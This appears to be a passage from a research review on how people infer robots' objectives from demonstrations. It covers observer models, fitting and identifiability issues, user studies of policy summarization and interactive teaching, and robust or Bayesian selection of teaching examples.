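Suppose 20 people watch the delivery robot in examples A and B, then predict whether it would take five extra actions to avoid two mud squares. The robot would do so if each square costs more than 2.5. The table is for a soft observer who measures lost reward, considers the usual five mud costs, and never guesses.

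| $\lambda$ | Predicted probability of "go around" | Log-likelihood if 14 of 20 people say so |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | −12.6 |
| 1 | 0.68 | −12.2 |
| 10 | 0.99 | −30.2 |

The answers nearly rule out a $\lambda$ of 10. But they are only about 1.45 times as probable with a $\lambda$ of 1 as with 0.1, so this question barely helps tell whether an observer learns from the examples or learns almost nothing.

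Two common penalties for complexity are the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria. For a model with $k$ fitted parameters and $n$ answers,

$$\mathrm{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L, \qquad \mathrm{BIC} = k\ln n - 2\ln L,$$

and the model with the lower score wins. If the researcher fits each person separately, $k$ has to include everyone's parameters. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, compared 526 formulas for how people value their own and others' payoffs, using data from 73 people. The winner had seven parameters, and the published scores imply a penalty for seven in total, although each person had their own set. With seven parameters counted for each person, the best four-parameter formula would have a lower AIC than the winner.

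Testing a model on held-out answers avoids this bookkeeping, but the researcher still has to decide what to hold out. A robot will use the model to choose new lists of examples, so the most relevant test is whether the model predicts the answers of people who saw lists it was not fitted to.

Fitting each person separately also takes many answers. Participants in the driving study answered only six questions each, too few to estimate even two parameters reliably. Pooling everyone's answers gives more data but hides how individuals reason. Under the win-stay rule, for example, people who each hold one guess can produce the same averages as a single soft observer.

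### What the answers cannot separate

With lost reward as the distance, the soft likelihood depends on $\lambda$ and the reward only through their product. Under the candidate objective with a penalty of 1 for each action and 0.5 for mud, the detour in example A loses 1.5 points, so an observer with a $\lambda$ of 1 multiplies that candidate's weight by $e^{-1.5}$, or 0.22. If every penalty is doubled and $\lambda$ is halved, the detour loses 3 points and the factor is $e^{-0.5 \times 3}$, which is still 0.22. The same holds for every example and candidate, so no question about the robot's behavior can distinguish the two versions.

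Researchers therefore have to fix the scale by convention, as in the delivery task, and can compare a fitted $\lambda$ only with values from tasks that use the same convention. When the distance is physical, $\lambda$ has a unit, such as "per meter", and no convention is needed. In Stanley and colleagues' model, weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 predicted the same behavior as 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, so their fitting program often failed to converge until they added a small penalty for large weights, which pulled the estimates slightly toward zero.

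A strong prior can look like weak updating. Suppose a passenger sees a car merge ahead of another and is then 60 percent sure that it is hasty. They may have started at 50 percent and treated the merge as weak evidence, with likelihoods of 0.6 for a hasty car and 0.4 for a cautious one. Or they may have started at 25 percent and treated it as strong evidence, with likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.2. Asking how likely they think the car is to be hasty before they see the first example would distinguish these explanations. Showing them a second merge would too, because it should raise their belief to 69 percent in the first case and 87 percent in the second.

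Noisy answering can also look like noisy inference. In the delivery example, an observer with a $\lambda$ of 10 who guesses on 64 percent of questions would say "go around" with probability 0.68, the same as an observer with a $\lambda$ of 1 who never guesses. To tell them apart, the researcher can ask a question that has the same answer under every candidate objective, such as whether the robot would take one extra action to avoid three mud squares. The observer who never guesses always gets this right, but the guesser gets it right only 68 percent of the time. The researcher can also show more examples. If people see A and B three times each before the original question, the probability of saying "go around" rises to 0.84 for the observer who never guesses and stays at 0.68 for the guesser.

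Stanley and colleagues used a single parameter both for how erratically a person answers and for how erratic that person believes someone else to be. They acknowledge that these differ, but their series of games were too short to estimate both. They checked what their method could recover by generating answers from 945 simulated pairs of players with known parameters. The fitted prior beliefs about the other player's altruism correlated with the true ones at 0.89. A check like this takes little work and shows in advance which parameters an experiment can measure.

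People may also use evidence that the model omits. *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone* reports that people can infer someone's preferences from how quickly that person decides. If a robot visibly hesitates before a detour, some observers will learn from the pause, and a researcher who fits a model only to paths will attribute that learning to the path.

### Exemplar-based and hybrid models of the driving ratings

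To compare several models, Huang averaged the driving participants' ratings of the possible paths within each group and correlated these averages with the probabilities each model gave to the paths. A correlation allows any straight-line relation between probability and rating, so it works as a loose response rule shared by all participants. Huang does not report fitting $\tau$ or $\lambda$ to the ratings.

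| Model | Correlation with average ratings | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Five approximate-inference models | 0.34 to 0.40 | 12% to 16% |
| Exemplar-based prediction | 0.40 | 16% |
| Hybrids of the two | 0.40 to 0.61 | 16% to 37% |

Exemplar-based prediction skips the objective. People compare the new situation with those they remember and expect the car to do something similar:

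$$P_{\text{ex}}(\xi) \propto \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_E(E, E_i)\; g_T(\xi, \xi_i).$$

The similarity of situations $g_E$ is 1 if both are of the same type, such as merging, and 0 otherwise. The similarity of paths $g_T$ is 0 if they follow different strategies. If they follow the same strategy, Huang's thesis sets $g_T$ equal to the physical distance between them, which would make a path more likely the farther it was from the remembered one. According to the accompanying explanation, closer paths should count as more likely, so this may be a slip in the text.

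The hybrid takes the smaller of the two predictions for each path:

$$P_{\text{hyb}}(\xi) \propto \min\big(P_{\text{inf}}(\xi),\, P_{\text{ex}}(\xi)\big),$$

where $P_{\text{inf}}$ is the prediction from the inferred objective. It describes a cautious person who expects a path only if both ways of thinking support it. In this invented case, a passenger has seen the car merge ahead of another car, leaving a wide gap, but has never seen it merge behind one. Both predictions add up to one before the comparison.

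| Path in the new situation | Inferred objective | Remembered examples | Smaller value | Hybrid prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead, narrow gap | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Ahead, wide gap | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Behind, narrow gap | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behind, wide gap | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The inferred objective alone favors merging behind with a narrow gap. The hybrid rules that out because the passenger has never seen the car merge behind, and it assigns a higher probability to merging ahead with a wide gap than either of its parts does. If the passenger then sees the car merge behind once, the remembered examples might give the four paths weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. The hybrid would then assign 0.40 to each of the two middle paths, even if the inferred objective did not change. The hybrid thus accounts for the benefit of showing every strategy.

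In the journal version, Huang and colleagues call their new hybrid model stronger, and a correlation of 0.61 is clearly better than 0.40. But some improvement was almost guaranteed, because they built the hybrid after finding that coverage mattered, included that finding in the path similarity, and tested the model on the ratings from the same experiments. They also report only a range for the hybrids, whose lower end is no better than remembered examples alone, and don't identify which observer model produced the 0.61.

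The formula also gives zero to every path in a merging situation if someone has seen no merging examples, just as it gives zero to an unseen strategy if they have seen its opposite. But people who had seen neither strategy did better than those who had seen only the opposite one. Adding a guess rate would fix this mismatch, since people with nothing to recall could guess. Nobody has reported using the hybrid to choose examples for new participants.

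A stronger test would use situations where memory and inference lead to opposite answers. *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* describes such a design. Participants watched agents choose slot machines and already knew what each agent liked. Copying an agent works if its tastes are similar but leads to the worst machines if they are opposite. For the delivery robot, a researcher could show a two-action detour around one mud square, then ask about a similar-looking corridor where the detour takes six extra actions. Someone who relies on memory will expect a detour, while someone who has inferred roughly the right mud cost will expect the robot to cross.

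### Inferring preferences from other people's choices

Cognitive scientists have compared such models with more data. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) gave 85 students cards showing 47 choices that other people had supposedly made. One group saw choices between bags of candy, and the other saw choices between sets of electric shocks. Each student ranked the choices by how strongly they suggested that the person making them liked, or could tolerate, one particular item, X. Their earlier paper, *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, introduced a new task because existing data were not detailed enough to test the theory thoroughly.

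The main model uses Bayes' rule to infer the value of each item from a choice, and assumes that the probability of choosing an option increases exponentially with its value. Without any fitting to the students' answers, the model's ranking correlated with their average ranking at 0.98 for candy and 0.90 for shocks. An alternative model based only on how likely the choice would be if the person valued X most had correlations of −0.51 and −0.28. It ranks choices with only one option near the top, because someone who values X most is certain to take the only bag available. A robot that picked examples only because they were probable under its true objective would make the same mistake.

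Another rival model predicted the rankings from visible features of each choice, such as the number of items passed up. Jern and colleagues fitted it on some of the choices and tested it on five others, repeating this 500 times with different splits. On the held-out choices it averaged 0.77 for candy and 0.69 for shocks, while the inference model averaged 0.98 and 0.90. A version that discouraged large feature weights reached 0.85 and 0.88, so the inference model was only slightly better for shocks.

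Individual students also differed from the average. For 21 of the 39 students in the shock group, a single feature described the student better than the inference model did. This comparison somewhat favors features, because the researchers could choose the best one for each student after seeing the rankings. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a correlation of 0.90 with an average as evidence that most people reason as the model does.

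High correlations also did not settle important details of the model. Changing the prior over item values hardly affected the fit, and for candy, three rules for how people choose gave correlations between 0.96 and 0.98. Even a model that assumes people always pick the best option made nearly the same predictions in this experiment. That model is the counterpart of the exact observer, so even with 47 choices and a near-perfect fit, the experiment could not distinguish exact from approximate inference.

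Jern and colleagues designed eight pairs of choices that could distinguish the probabilistic model from the perfect-choice model. In some pairs, one person made a choice once and another made the identical choice several times. The repeats give no extra information to an observer who assumes people choose perfectly. Thirty online participants judged which of the two people liked X more. In all eight pairs, their average answer favored the same person as the probabilistic model, while the perfect-choice model predicted a tie.

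This result is also evidence against the tolerance update, which gains nothing from repetition either. Yet the list that taught people best in the driving study came from a tolerance update. The two findings may be compatible, because repetition may be better evidence about a person than about a robot. A person's taste in candy can vary from day to day, while a robot that repeats a path in the same situation is just running the same program.

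Stanley and colleagues had 83 students watch four computer characters choose between ways of splitting points with someone else and make 160 predictions each. The characters had fixed preferences, such as maximizing their own points or the total for both. A model that updates a belief over graded weights had a total loss (negative log-likelihood) of 5,811. The loss was 10,684 for a model that never learned and 12,058 for one that used only the character's latest choice. The researchers also searched more than 15,000 models in which people sort others into a few fixed types, and the best had a loss of about 8,470.

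Assigning a probability of one half to each of the 13,280 predictions would give a total loss of about 9,205. Both of the simpler learning models did worse than that, so beating them is weak evidence for a model. The winning model gave the students' answers a typical probability of about 65 percent, compared with 53 percent for the best model with fixed types. That gap is far too large for extra parameters to explain, and it suggests that people can learn graded trade-offs, as Huang's observers do.

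However, the characters faced the same eight kinds of choice repeatedly, and none of the rival models predicted a choice from what the character had done before in the same kind of choice. Students could have succeeded by recalling those earlier choices, so the study doesn't show whether inference beats exemplar-based prediction.

Research on more complex behavior also favors models based on inference. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to infer goals and actions in block-building tasks. Their model simulates how a body would carry out each plan, including how blocks fall, and assigns lower probability to plans that take more effort. It matched people's judgments better than simple rules based on the distance between block arrangements, a robot planner without gravity, and a version of ChatGPT. The researchers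 registered the simple rules before collecting data, which was not done for Huang's hybrid. But the results barely changed with the parameter that corresponds to $\lambda$, so, like the candy rankings, they support the general theory but don't provide the value of $\lambda$ that a designer needs.

People don't always infer preferences when they watch someone choose. *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation* compared four models of learning from a demonstrator, one of which inferred the demonstrator's preferences. The paper favors a simpler account, in which seeing someone take an action makes that action more attractive. But its participants were choosing for themselves, and someone who has to predict a robot may have more reason to think about its objective.

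A researcher could also train a machine learning model directly on people's answers, without starting from a theory. Ho and Griffiths review attempts to do this for choices between gambles. With 90 pairs of gambles to learn from, psychological models tended to predict choices better than machine learning models. With more than 10,000, a neural network predicted them better than every existing theory, though a mixture of classic theories did equally well and needed less data. The driving study tested people on only six situations, so for now a model of people observing robots has to get most of its structure from theory.

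### Why the best fit may not teach best

To choose examples, a robot only needs to identify the list of examples that will teach people most. Suppose people who see one of three lists later predict the robot correctly 40, 50 or 55 percent of the time. Model A forecasts 41, 54 and 52 percent, and model B forecasts 20, 30 and 35 percent. Model A's forecasts are off by less than 3 points on average, while model B's are all 20 points too low. But the robot would choose the best list, the third, only if it used model B, because model A ranks the second list highest.

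Choosing examples with a model also makes the model's errors worse. A robot that searches thousands of situations for the one with the highest predicted benefit will tend to find situations where the model overestimates what people learn. A model that fits ordinary examples well may still predict poorly in these extreme cases. For instance, the single driving example chosen for the exact observer depended on differences too small for people to see.

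Models that fit the data equally well can imply very different choices of examples. The exemplar-based model and the best approximate-inference model both had a correlation of 0.40 with the driving ratings. Under the exemplar-based model, people should see at least one example of every strategy, regardless of what the examples reveal about the weights, whereas under the approximate-inference model they should see examples that separate objectives, even if all of them show the same strategy.

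Conversely, a better estimate of a parameter may change the expected results more than it changes which list to choose. Huang simulated observers whose $\tau$ or $\lambda$ differed by a factor of two from the value used to choose the examples. Observers who were slower to rule out objectives learned almost nothing from any list, while quicker ones did well with all the lists chosen using lost reward or physical distance. A designer who measured $\lambda$ would have known whether to expect success, but would have had little reason to prefer one of these lists over another.

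A two-stage experiment could test both how well the models fit people's predictions and how well the chosen examples teach. In the first stage, each participant would say what they expect of the robot, watch a randomly drawn list of examples, and predict the robot's behavior in a few dozen situations. These would include some where every objective gives the same answer and some where remembering the examples and inferring the objective lead to different predictions. The researchers would fit the exact, approximate, exemplar-based and hybrid models to the predictions from some of the lists, test them on the rest, and then fix all the parameters.

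In the second stage, the researchers would use each model to choose several lists and randomly assign new people to them. Another group would see one random example of each strategy. Everyone would take the same prediction test. Comparing the groups' accuracy would show which model's lists teach best, and comparing each model's forecasts with people's answers would show which model fits best on the chosen lists. The groups would have to be several times larger than in the driving study, and larger still if lists chosen with the same model vary a lot. If the random examples of each strategy taught as well as the models' lists, a designer could skip the fitting.

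## Choosing examples when the observer's way of reasoning is unknown or varies

A robot usually has to teach a particular passenger or co-worker, but even a well-fitted observer model may describe only the average person. That passenger or co-worker might infer an objective, expect the robot to repeat what it did in similar situations, or do some of both, as in Huang's hybrid model. Examples chosen for one way of reasoning can work poorly for someone who reasons in another.

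### Copying in one task, inferring in another

The clearest evidence that people reason differently comes from *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019). The researchers compared observers who infer a software agent's objective with observers who copy, expecting the agent to do what it did in the most similar cases. They chose examples for the inferring observer with Brown and Niekum's set cover method. For the copying observer, they added one state at a time, always the one that left the fewest wrong predictions about the remaining states.

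They then gave each of 147 online participants one task and one list. In the medical task, the agent decided which of two drugs, if any, to give a simulated HIV patient, and participants saw the patient's six blood measurements as bars. In the grid task, the agent moved between tiles of five colors that carried different rewards. Participants predicted nine actions in new states, then described how they had decided.

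In the medical task, 78 percent of participants described copying, and only one described anything like inferring an objective. People who saw the list chosen for people who copy got 45 percent of the predictions right, compared with 33 percent for the other list (p < 0.001). Guessing would have gotten 25 percent right.

In the grid task, 27 percent of participants (20 people) described inferring an objective, 15 percent (11 people) described copying, and the rest gave answers too vague to classify. The two lists led to almost identical accuracy, 38 and 37 percent (p = 0.24), and the list made no difference even among those who described inferring. But those who described inferring averaged 66 percent, while those who described copying averaged 27 percent, not far above the 20 percent expected from guessing.

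Lage and colleagues suspect that people copy more in unfamiliar tasks. They had also expected the medical task to discourage inference, because people can't easily tell what a drug will do to the bars. The effect of a step to the left on a grid is obvious. Someone who can't foresee an action's effects can't plan as the agent does, even if they know its objective.

The advantage of the matched list in the medical task may be overstated, because the researchers picked test states on which the mismatched list did badly in simulation. Across all the states left off the lists, a program that copied was right 89 percent of the time with the matched list and 76 percent with the mismatched one. On the nine test states, these figures were 67 and 33 percent. People might also have shown a smaller difference on ordinary states. In addition, the copying list had 12 separate states, while the other had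 four runs of three consecutive states, which probably resembled one another more. People may have done better with the copying list simply because it showed them more varied cases.

### How far to trust people's accounts

A later study, *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, found much more inference. Of the 25 people who had to explain their predictions, 15 reasoned mostly from rewards and penalties, and two mostly copied. Four mostly restated the task, three mostly said how confident or confused they were, and one fit none of these categories.

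Two coders produced these labels by sorting 363 written explanations. They agreed on 78 percent of the 72 explanations that both of them read. Since coders sometimes agree by luck, the thesis also reports Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The value was 0.63, which implies chance agreement of about 41 percent. The coders got 63 percent of the way from there to perfect agreement, which the thesis calls moderate. Single labels are therefore not very reliable, but each person gave about 14 explanations and the thesis classified people by their most frequent type, so some of the errors should cancel out.

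The study partly tested whether having to explain changed how people reasoned, because 14 other participants saw the same demonstrations and practice tests without explaining anything. Of the 25 who explained, 13 explained their own predictions, while 12 also corrected a wrong path the robot might have taken. The teaching condition had no significant effect on how often people found the best path (p = 0.53) or on the reward they lost (p = 0.70). Thirty people came back a day or so later, and the condition again had no significant effect on either measure (p = 0.87 and p = 0.93). The groups that explained improved slightly between the two tests while the control group got slightly worse, which the thesis interprets as a sign of better retention, but this difference wasn't significant (p = 0.59 for best paths and p = 0.23 for lost reward). With only eight to 12 people returning in each group,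 the study could easily have missed a real effect.

Self-reports have other weaknesses. People don't always know how they reached an answer, and participants in the study by Lage and colleagues had to reconstruct their reasoning after making all their predictions. The categories are also imprecise. One person in the grid task wrote about comparing the colors to see which was more frequent. The researchers counted this as copying, but it could equally be a first step toward working out which colors the agent likes. In the thesis, any talk of features and their costs counted as reasoning from rewards, so a person who had only noticed that the robot avoids yellow squares might have qualified.

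These problems make the exact percentages doubtful, but they can hardly explain the difference between tasks in the first study. Only one of 72 people in the medical task described inferring an objective, compared with 20 of 75 in the grid task, and both counts came from the same kind of coding.

In both studies, people who reasoned about objectives tended to predict best, but that doesn't prove that inferring objectives improves predictions. Attentive people may be more likely both to infer and to answer correctly, and understanding the agent gives people something definite to write about. The thesis provides little evidence about copying, since only two people mostly did it.

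### What a wrong model costs in simulation

Researchers know exactly how each simulated observer reasons, so they can measure the loss from choosing examples for the wrong kind of observer. The table gives the accuracy of the simulated observers in Lage and colleagues' study on all states not on the lists used with people.

| Task and observer | Accuracy with the list chosen for this observer | Accuracy with the list chosen for the other observer |
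|---|---|---|
| Medical, copying | 89% | 76% |
| Medical, inferring | 91% | 44% |
| Grid, copying | 63% | 24% |
| Grid, inferring | 91% | 20% |

In the grid task, the inferring program remained unsure of the robot's objective when given the wrong list. The researchers picked these lists because they showed the pattern, but they found a similar pattern in a broader simulation with 75 repetitions. One exception was a small version of Pac-Man, in which the inferring program did about as well with a list chosen for copying as with one chosen for inference.

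Huang ran a similar cross-test with observers who all infer an objective but judge the fit of an example differently. The test paired six observers, one exact and five approximate, with seven lists of examples, one chosen for each observer and one drawn at random. The score was the observer's final belief in the car's true objective. Each observer learned best from its own list, as expected, because the program had chosen that list to raise that observer's belief.

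The lists chosen with physical distance did well across observers, whether they used the tolerance or the soft update. A plausible reason is that two paths far apart on the road usually differ in other ways too. A car that ends up several meters ahead of another instead of behind it has followed a different strategy, and under many objectives its reward is also quite different.

This makes physical distance a sensible default for a driving robot whose designer doesn't know how people compare paths. But every observer in the test inferred an objective from the same 1,000 candidates, so the test can't show whether these lists of examples would also suit someone who predicts by recalling similar cases.

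A designer can also pick the right kind of observer but misjudge how readily it gives up an objective. Huang tested this in the simulations described earlier by making the tolerance $\tau$ or the rate $\lambda$ wrong by a factor of two. Observers that gave up objectives more slowly than assumed learned almost nothing. Quicker observers did well with most of the lists chosen for approximate observers, but could not learn from the random list or the single example chosen for an exact observer.

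The delivery robot shows why the two errors have such different consequences. Suppose the designer assumes a $\lambda$ of 1 and measures distance by lost reward. "Two squares" means the pair of examples with two mud squares each, and "three squares" means the pair with three each.

| Actual $\lambda$ | Belief in the true mud cost after A and B | After two squares | After three squares |
|---|---|---|---|
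| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| 1 (assumed) | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

A designer who is unsure of $\lambda$ should therefore plan for a slower observer than seems likely and look for examples with wider margins. In this task, that precaution does not make the examples any worse for a quicker observer. Huang did not test whether slow observers would have learned from lists computed specifically for them.

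### Averaging over models or protecting the worst case

A robot that has to use one list for everybody can score each list on several observer models before choosing. Let $s_m(X)$ be how well list $X$ teaches an observer of type $m$, and let $w_m$ be the share of people of that type. The robot can maximize the average,

$$\arg\max_X \sum_m w_m\, s_m(X),$$

or it can choose the list whose least successful observer does best:

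$$\arg\max_X \min_m s_m(X).$$

The table compares three sets of examples for the delivery robot. Set 1 contains A and B, and set 2 contains the two examples with two mud squares each. For these two sets, the exact and soft observers' scores are their beliefs in the true mud cost, as calculated earlier, treated as success rates. The other scores are invented. Set 3 represents a longer list that shows every kind of choice the robot makes, which a copying observer needs.

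| Set | Exact observer | Soft observer | Copying observer | Equal average | Worst case | Average if 80% are soft and 10% are of each other type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

The robot should never choose set 1, because set 2 is at least as good for every type of observer. Set 3 has the best average when all types are weighted equally, though only by 0.01, and clearly has the best worst case. Set 2 is best if 80 percent of people are soft observers. If everyone is either a soft or a copying observer, set 3 is better than set 2 once more than about 36 percent copy.

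The two studies of people's explanations fall on opposite sides of that threshold. If 78 percent of people copied, as in the medical task, and the rest were soft observers, set 3 would succeed with 64 percent of people and set 2 with 44 percent. In the thesis, 17 people mostly either copied or reasoned from rewards, and two of them (about 12 percent) copied. With that mix, set 2 would succeed with 72 percent of people and set 3 with 61 percent. A designer would need to estimate the mix for their own task, since using a figure from another task could lead them to choose the wrong set.

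Protecting the worst case doesn't require an estimate of the mix, but it can give too much influence to a type of person who learns almost nothing from any list. Suppose the robot also considers a soft observer with a $\lambda$ of 0.1, who would give the true cost a probability of 0.22 after set 1 and 0.26 after set 2. If that probability were 0.24 after set 3, the robot would switch to set 2 under the worst-case rule to gain 0.02, while the copying observer's score fell from 0.65 to 0.35. A better rule is to compare each score with the best that any list achieves for the same type, and minimize the largest shortfall. That shortfall is 0.38 for set 1, 0.30 for set 2 and 0.17 for set 3, so the robot would keep set 3.

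The worst case is also harder than the average to optimize one example at a time. If one example would teach only soft observers and another only copying observers, neither would raise the lowest score by itself. A greedy program that maximizes the lowest score would therefore stop before adding either, although the two together would teach everyone. A greedy program that maximizes the average would continue, because the first example already raises the average.

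Whether any one list of examples can serve everyone reasonably well depends on the task. In a short companion paper, *Toward Robust Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) looked for lists that work both for programs that copy the robot's behavior and for programs that infer its objective. In Pac-Man and the medical task, some lists worked better than others when the program reasoned in an unexpected way. In the medical task, for instance, changing how broadly the copying model judged similarity produced a list from which the inferring program could also learn well. In the grid task, no list taught both. Teaching everyone in such a task requires showing different people different examples.

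### Testing the person and adapting

To choose between lists for a particular person, the robot can ask a question that different types of observer would answer differently. It then uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about the person's type, as it does after asking which features they noticed.

To tell memory from inference, the delivery robot could use the earlier question about a six-action detour with people who have seen example A. People who copy should expect the detour, and people who infer should expect the robot to cross the mud. We assume a 5 percent chance that a person of either type gives the other answer by mistake.

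If 10 percent of people copy, an answer of "detour" raises the probability that this person copies to 68 percent, and the robot should switch from set 2 to set 3. Asking everyone this question and choosing the set accordingly would raise the average success rate from 0.75 to 0.77. If exact, soft and copying observers were equally common, the rate would rise from 0.72 to 0.80. A question about reasoning is most useful when the robot has little idea how the person reasons. These figures exclude the effect of anything the person learns from the question, and they are based on each person reasoning in one way throughout the lesson. In the thesis, people's explanations were often of more than one type.

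Existing methods mostly estimate what a person believes and take the way they learn as given. *PPS* (Qian, Huang and Unhelkar) describes a robot that alternates between short quizzes and examples. The robot starts with a set of policies the person might think it follows, then asks the person what it would do in the situations that should best reveal which policy they have in mind. The method assumes that the person picks one policy at the start of each quiz, with probability proportional to their belief in it, and uses it to answer the whole quiz. Such a person resembles the observer who holds a single guess at a time.

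After a quiz, the robot finds the policy $z$ that best explains the answers and updates its estimate $b$ of the person's belief. With the setting that Qian and colleagues used in their experiments, their formula simplifies to

$$b_{\text{new}}(\pi_i) = \frac{2\,b(\pi_i) + \mathbb{1}[i = z]}{3}.$$

Each quiz moves the robot's estimate a third of the way toward the policy that fits the person's answers. If five policies start out equally likely, and the answers suggest that the person believes the penalty for mud is 1.5, the probability of the matching policy rises from 0.20 to 0.47. A second quiz with the same result raises it to 0.64. A single quiz never makes the robot certain, which limits the effect of careless answers. The robot then chooses the examples that should most increase the person's belief in its true policy.

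Qian and colleagues also considered asking people what they believed, but found that people often understood the robot too little to describe their beliefs. Even a clear description would be hard to convert into probabilities. The researchers tested the method in simulation and in a randomized study with 30 people, and concluded that personalized lists are useful, though a study that small can reliably detect only large differences.

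Because the candidates in this method are policies rather than objectives, a designer could include policies that no objective would produce, such as always going around mud. The robot could then detect that a person has learned one of its habits without understanding the reason for it.

A robot might not need to know how a person learns if it can see what they currently expect. *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) compares two teachers in a simulated driving task. One had the learner's exact update rule and, at each step, chose the demonstration that would bring the learner's estimate of the objective closest to the target. The other didn't have the rule and had only a noisy estimate of the learner's current behavior. It did nearly as well as the first, and the learner learned much faster with either teacher than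 from random demonstrations.

The learners in this experiment were all programs that inferred a reward. A program's current behavior is also much easier to examine than a person's expectations, which a robot must infer from a few answers. The best evidence that adaptation helps people is still the feedback study by Lee and colleagues, which combined adaptation with tests and corrections.

### Letting people request examples

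The person can also choose some of the examples. Someone who wonders whether a rescue robot would put out a fire before picking up a patient can set up that situation and see. Qian and Unhelkar (2022), in *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, tested this with 24 people and three simulated robots, one for rescue, one for navigating a room and one for sorting recycling. Each person learned about all three robots, using a different method for each, and could see 25 actions per robot. With the direct method, a program chose all the examples using Huang and colleagues' approach. With the custom method, participants chose every situation. With the hybrid method, they could divide the 25 actions between the program's examples and their own requests.

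Participants then predicted each robot's actions in 20 multiple-choice questions and did well overall, averaging 75 percent. The teaching method did not significantly affect these predictions (p = 0.17) or how well people ranked the robot's priorities (p = 0.22), but it did significantly affect how they rated the learning experience (p = 0.049).

Qian and Unhelkar conclude that the hybrid method is better than the direct one because its average scores were higher for all three robots. The largest difference was 90 percent to 68 percent, for the recycling robot. But each person used only one method per robot, so this comparison has only eight people per method. The hybrid and custom methods led to similar scores, so there is no sign that the program's examples helped beyond the ones people requested themselves.

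The number of separate situations may also have mattered more than who chose them. The program showed its examples in runs of five consecutive actions, so a person taught by the direct method saw five short stretches of behavior. Someone who requested single actions could see 25 unrelated situations. As in the medical task, variety changed along with the method of selection. An experiment could separate their effects by having the program choose 25 single actions too.

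Letting people request examples is appealing when the robot doesn't know how they reason, because people who copy can look up the cases they are missing and people who infer can test a hunch. Ninety-two percent of participants rated their own requests as important for learning. But people can ask only about gaps they are aware of. Someone who has never considered that the delivery robot gains something from a recharge station is unlikely to request an example with one. Three quarters of participants wanted both kinds of example and preferred to decide the balance themselves.

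### When the teacher's picture is out of date

A robot can also be wrong about what a person knows, even if it models their reasoning correctly, because the person may have learned something in its absence. Suppose the delivery robot assumes a person still considers five mud costs possible, but a colleague has already told the person that the mud cost is at least 2. Example A would then teach the person nothing, although the robot predicts that it will rule out two of the five costs.

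In their forthcoming conference paper *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, Mirenzi and Admoni (2027) measure this kind of error in bits, where one bit halves the set of possible objectives. If the learner has learned $D$ bits more than the teacher thinks, an example that the teacher expects to deliver $b^T$ bits delivers at least $b^T - D$. In the delivery case, the robot thinks the person is still considering five costs, but the person is considering only three, so $D$ is $\log_2(5/3)$, or 0.74. The robot also expects example A to deliver 0.74 bits, but it delivers none.

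Their remedy is for the learner to show the teacher what it has already learned. In their experiment, 101 people taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate by building two arrangements and marking the better one. After every two rounds, a simulated second teacher took over for two rounds, and participants could not see what it taught. In one condition, the robot gave no feedback on its progress. In another, it showed a pair of arrangements that summarized its average belief. In the third, it estimated what the participant thought it knew and showed the pair that would best correct that impression.

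The correcting statements left the robot's final estimate closer to the true objective than silence (p = 0.006) or the summaries (p = 0.018) did. These differences were small, at 0.30 and 0.24 standard deviations of the within-person differences. The final estimate also reflects what the second teacher taught, so Mirenzi and Admoni separately measured how much the participants' own rounds reduced regret. By that measure, correcting statements were better than silence (p = 0.038) but not significantly better than summaries (p = 0.48). It is therefore unclear whether people taught better because the statements addressed their particular misunderstanding or simply because they received some information.

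In this study, unlike the driving experiment, people taught and the robot learned. The robot's belief was a set of weighted guesses in a computer, so a program could work out exactly which statement was consistent with it. A passenger has no such record, and would also have to guess what the car thinks they know. The participants were wrong about the robot because someone else had taught it, and the robot's method of updating never changed. A car that doesn't know whether its passenger copies or infers could learn what the passenger expects from a remark such as "I already know it brakes for trucks", but not how they arrived at that expectation.

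## Bayesian teaching and its use in explaining machine learning models

The methods described so far look for the list of examples that scores best under some observer model. Bayesian teaching draws a list at random instead, giving each list a chance in proportion to how strongly it would lead a modeled learner to the right conclusion. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, proposed this rule as a theory of how people teach one another. For a list of examples $X$ and a true objective $\theta^*$, it is

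$$P_{\text{teach}}(X \mid \theta^*) \propto P_{\text{learn}}(\theta^* \mid X)^{\alpha}.$$

The exponent $\alpha$ sets how strongly the teacher favors better lists. In the limit of infinite $\alpha$, the teacher always picks the best list. When $\alpha = 0$, the teacher picks at random among all lists consistent with the objective. Shafto and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$ throughout.

The table applies the rule to three pairs of examples from the delivery task, using the soft observer's beliefs as calculated earlier.

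| Pair of examples | Belief in the true mud cost | Chance of this pair, $\alpha = 1$ | Chance of this pair, $\alpha = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.39 | 19% | 1% |
| Two mud squares each | 0.77 | 37% | 27% |
| Three mud squares each | 0.94 | 45% | 72% |

If the observer model is right, the randomness only makes the lesson worse. The average belief in the true cost is 0.78 with an $\alpha$ of 1 and 0.89 with an $\alpha$ of 5, compared with 0.94 for always showing the best pair. Shafto and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that always picking the best list is fragile, because the teacher must know exactly what the learner considers possible and how the learner updates.

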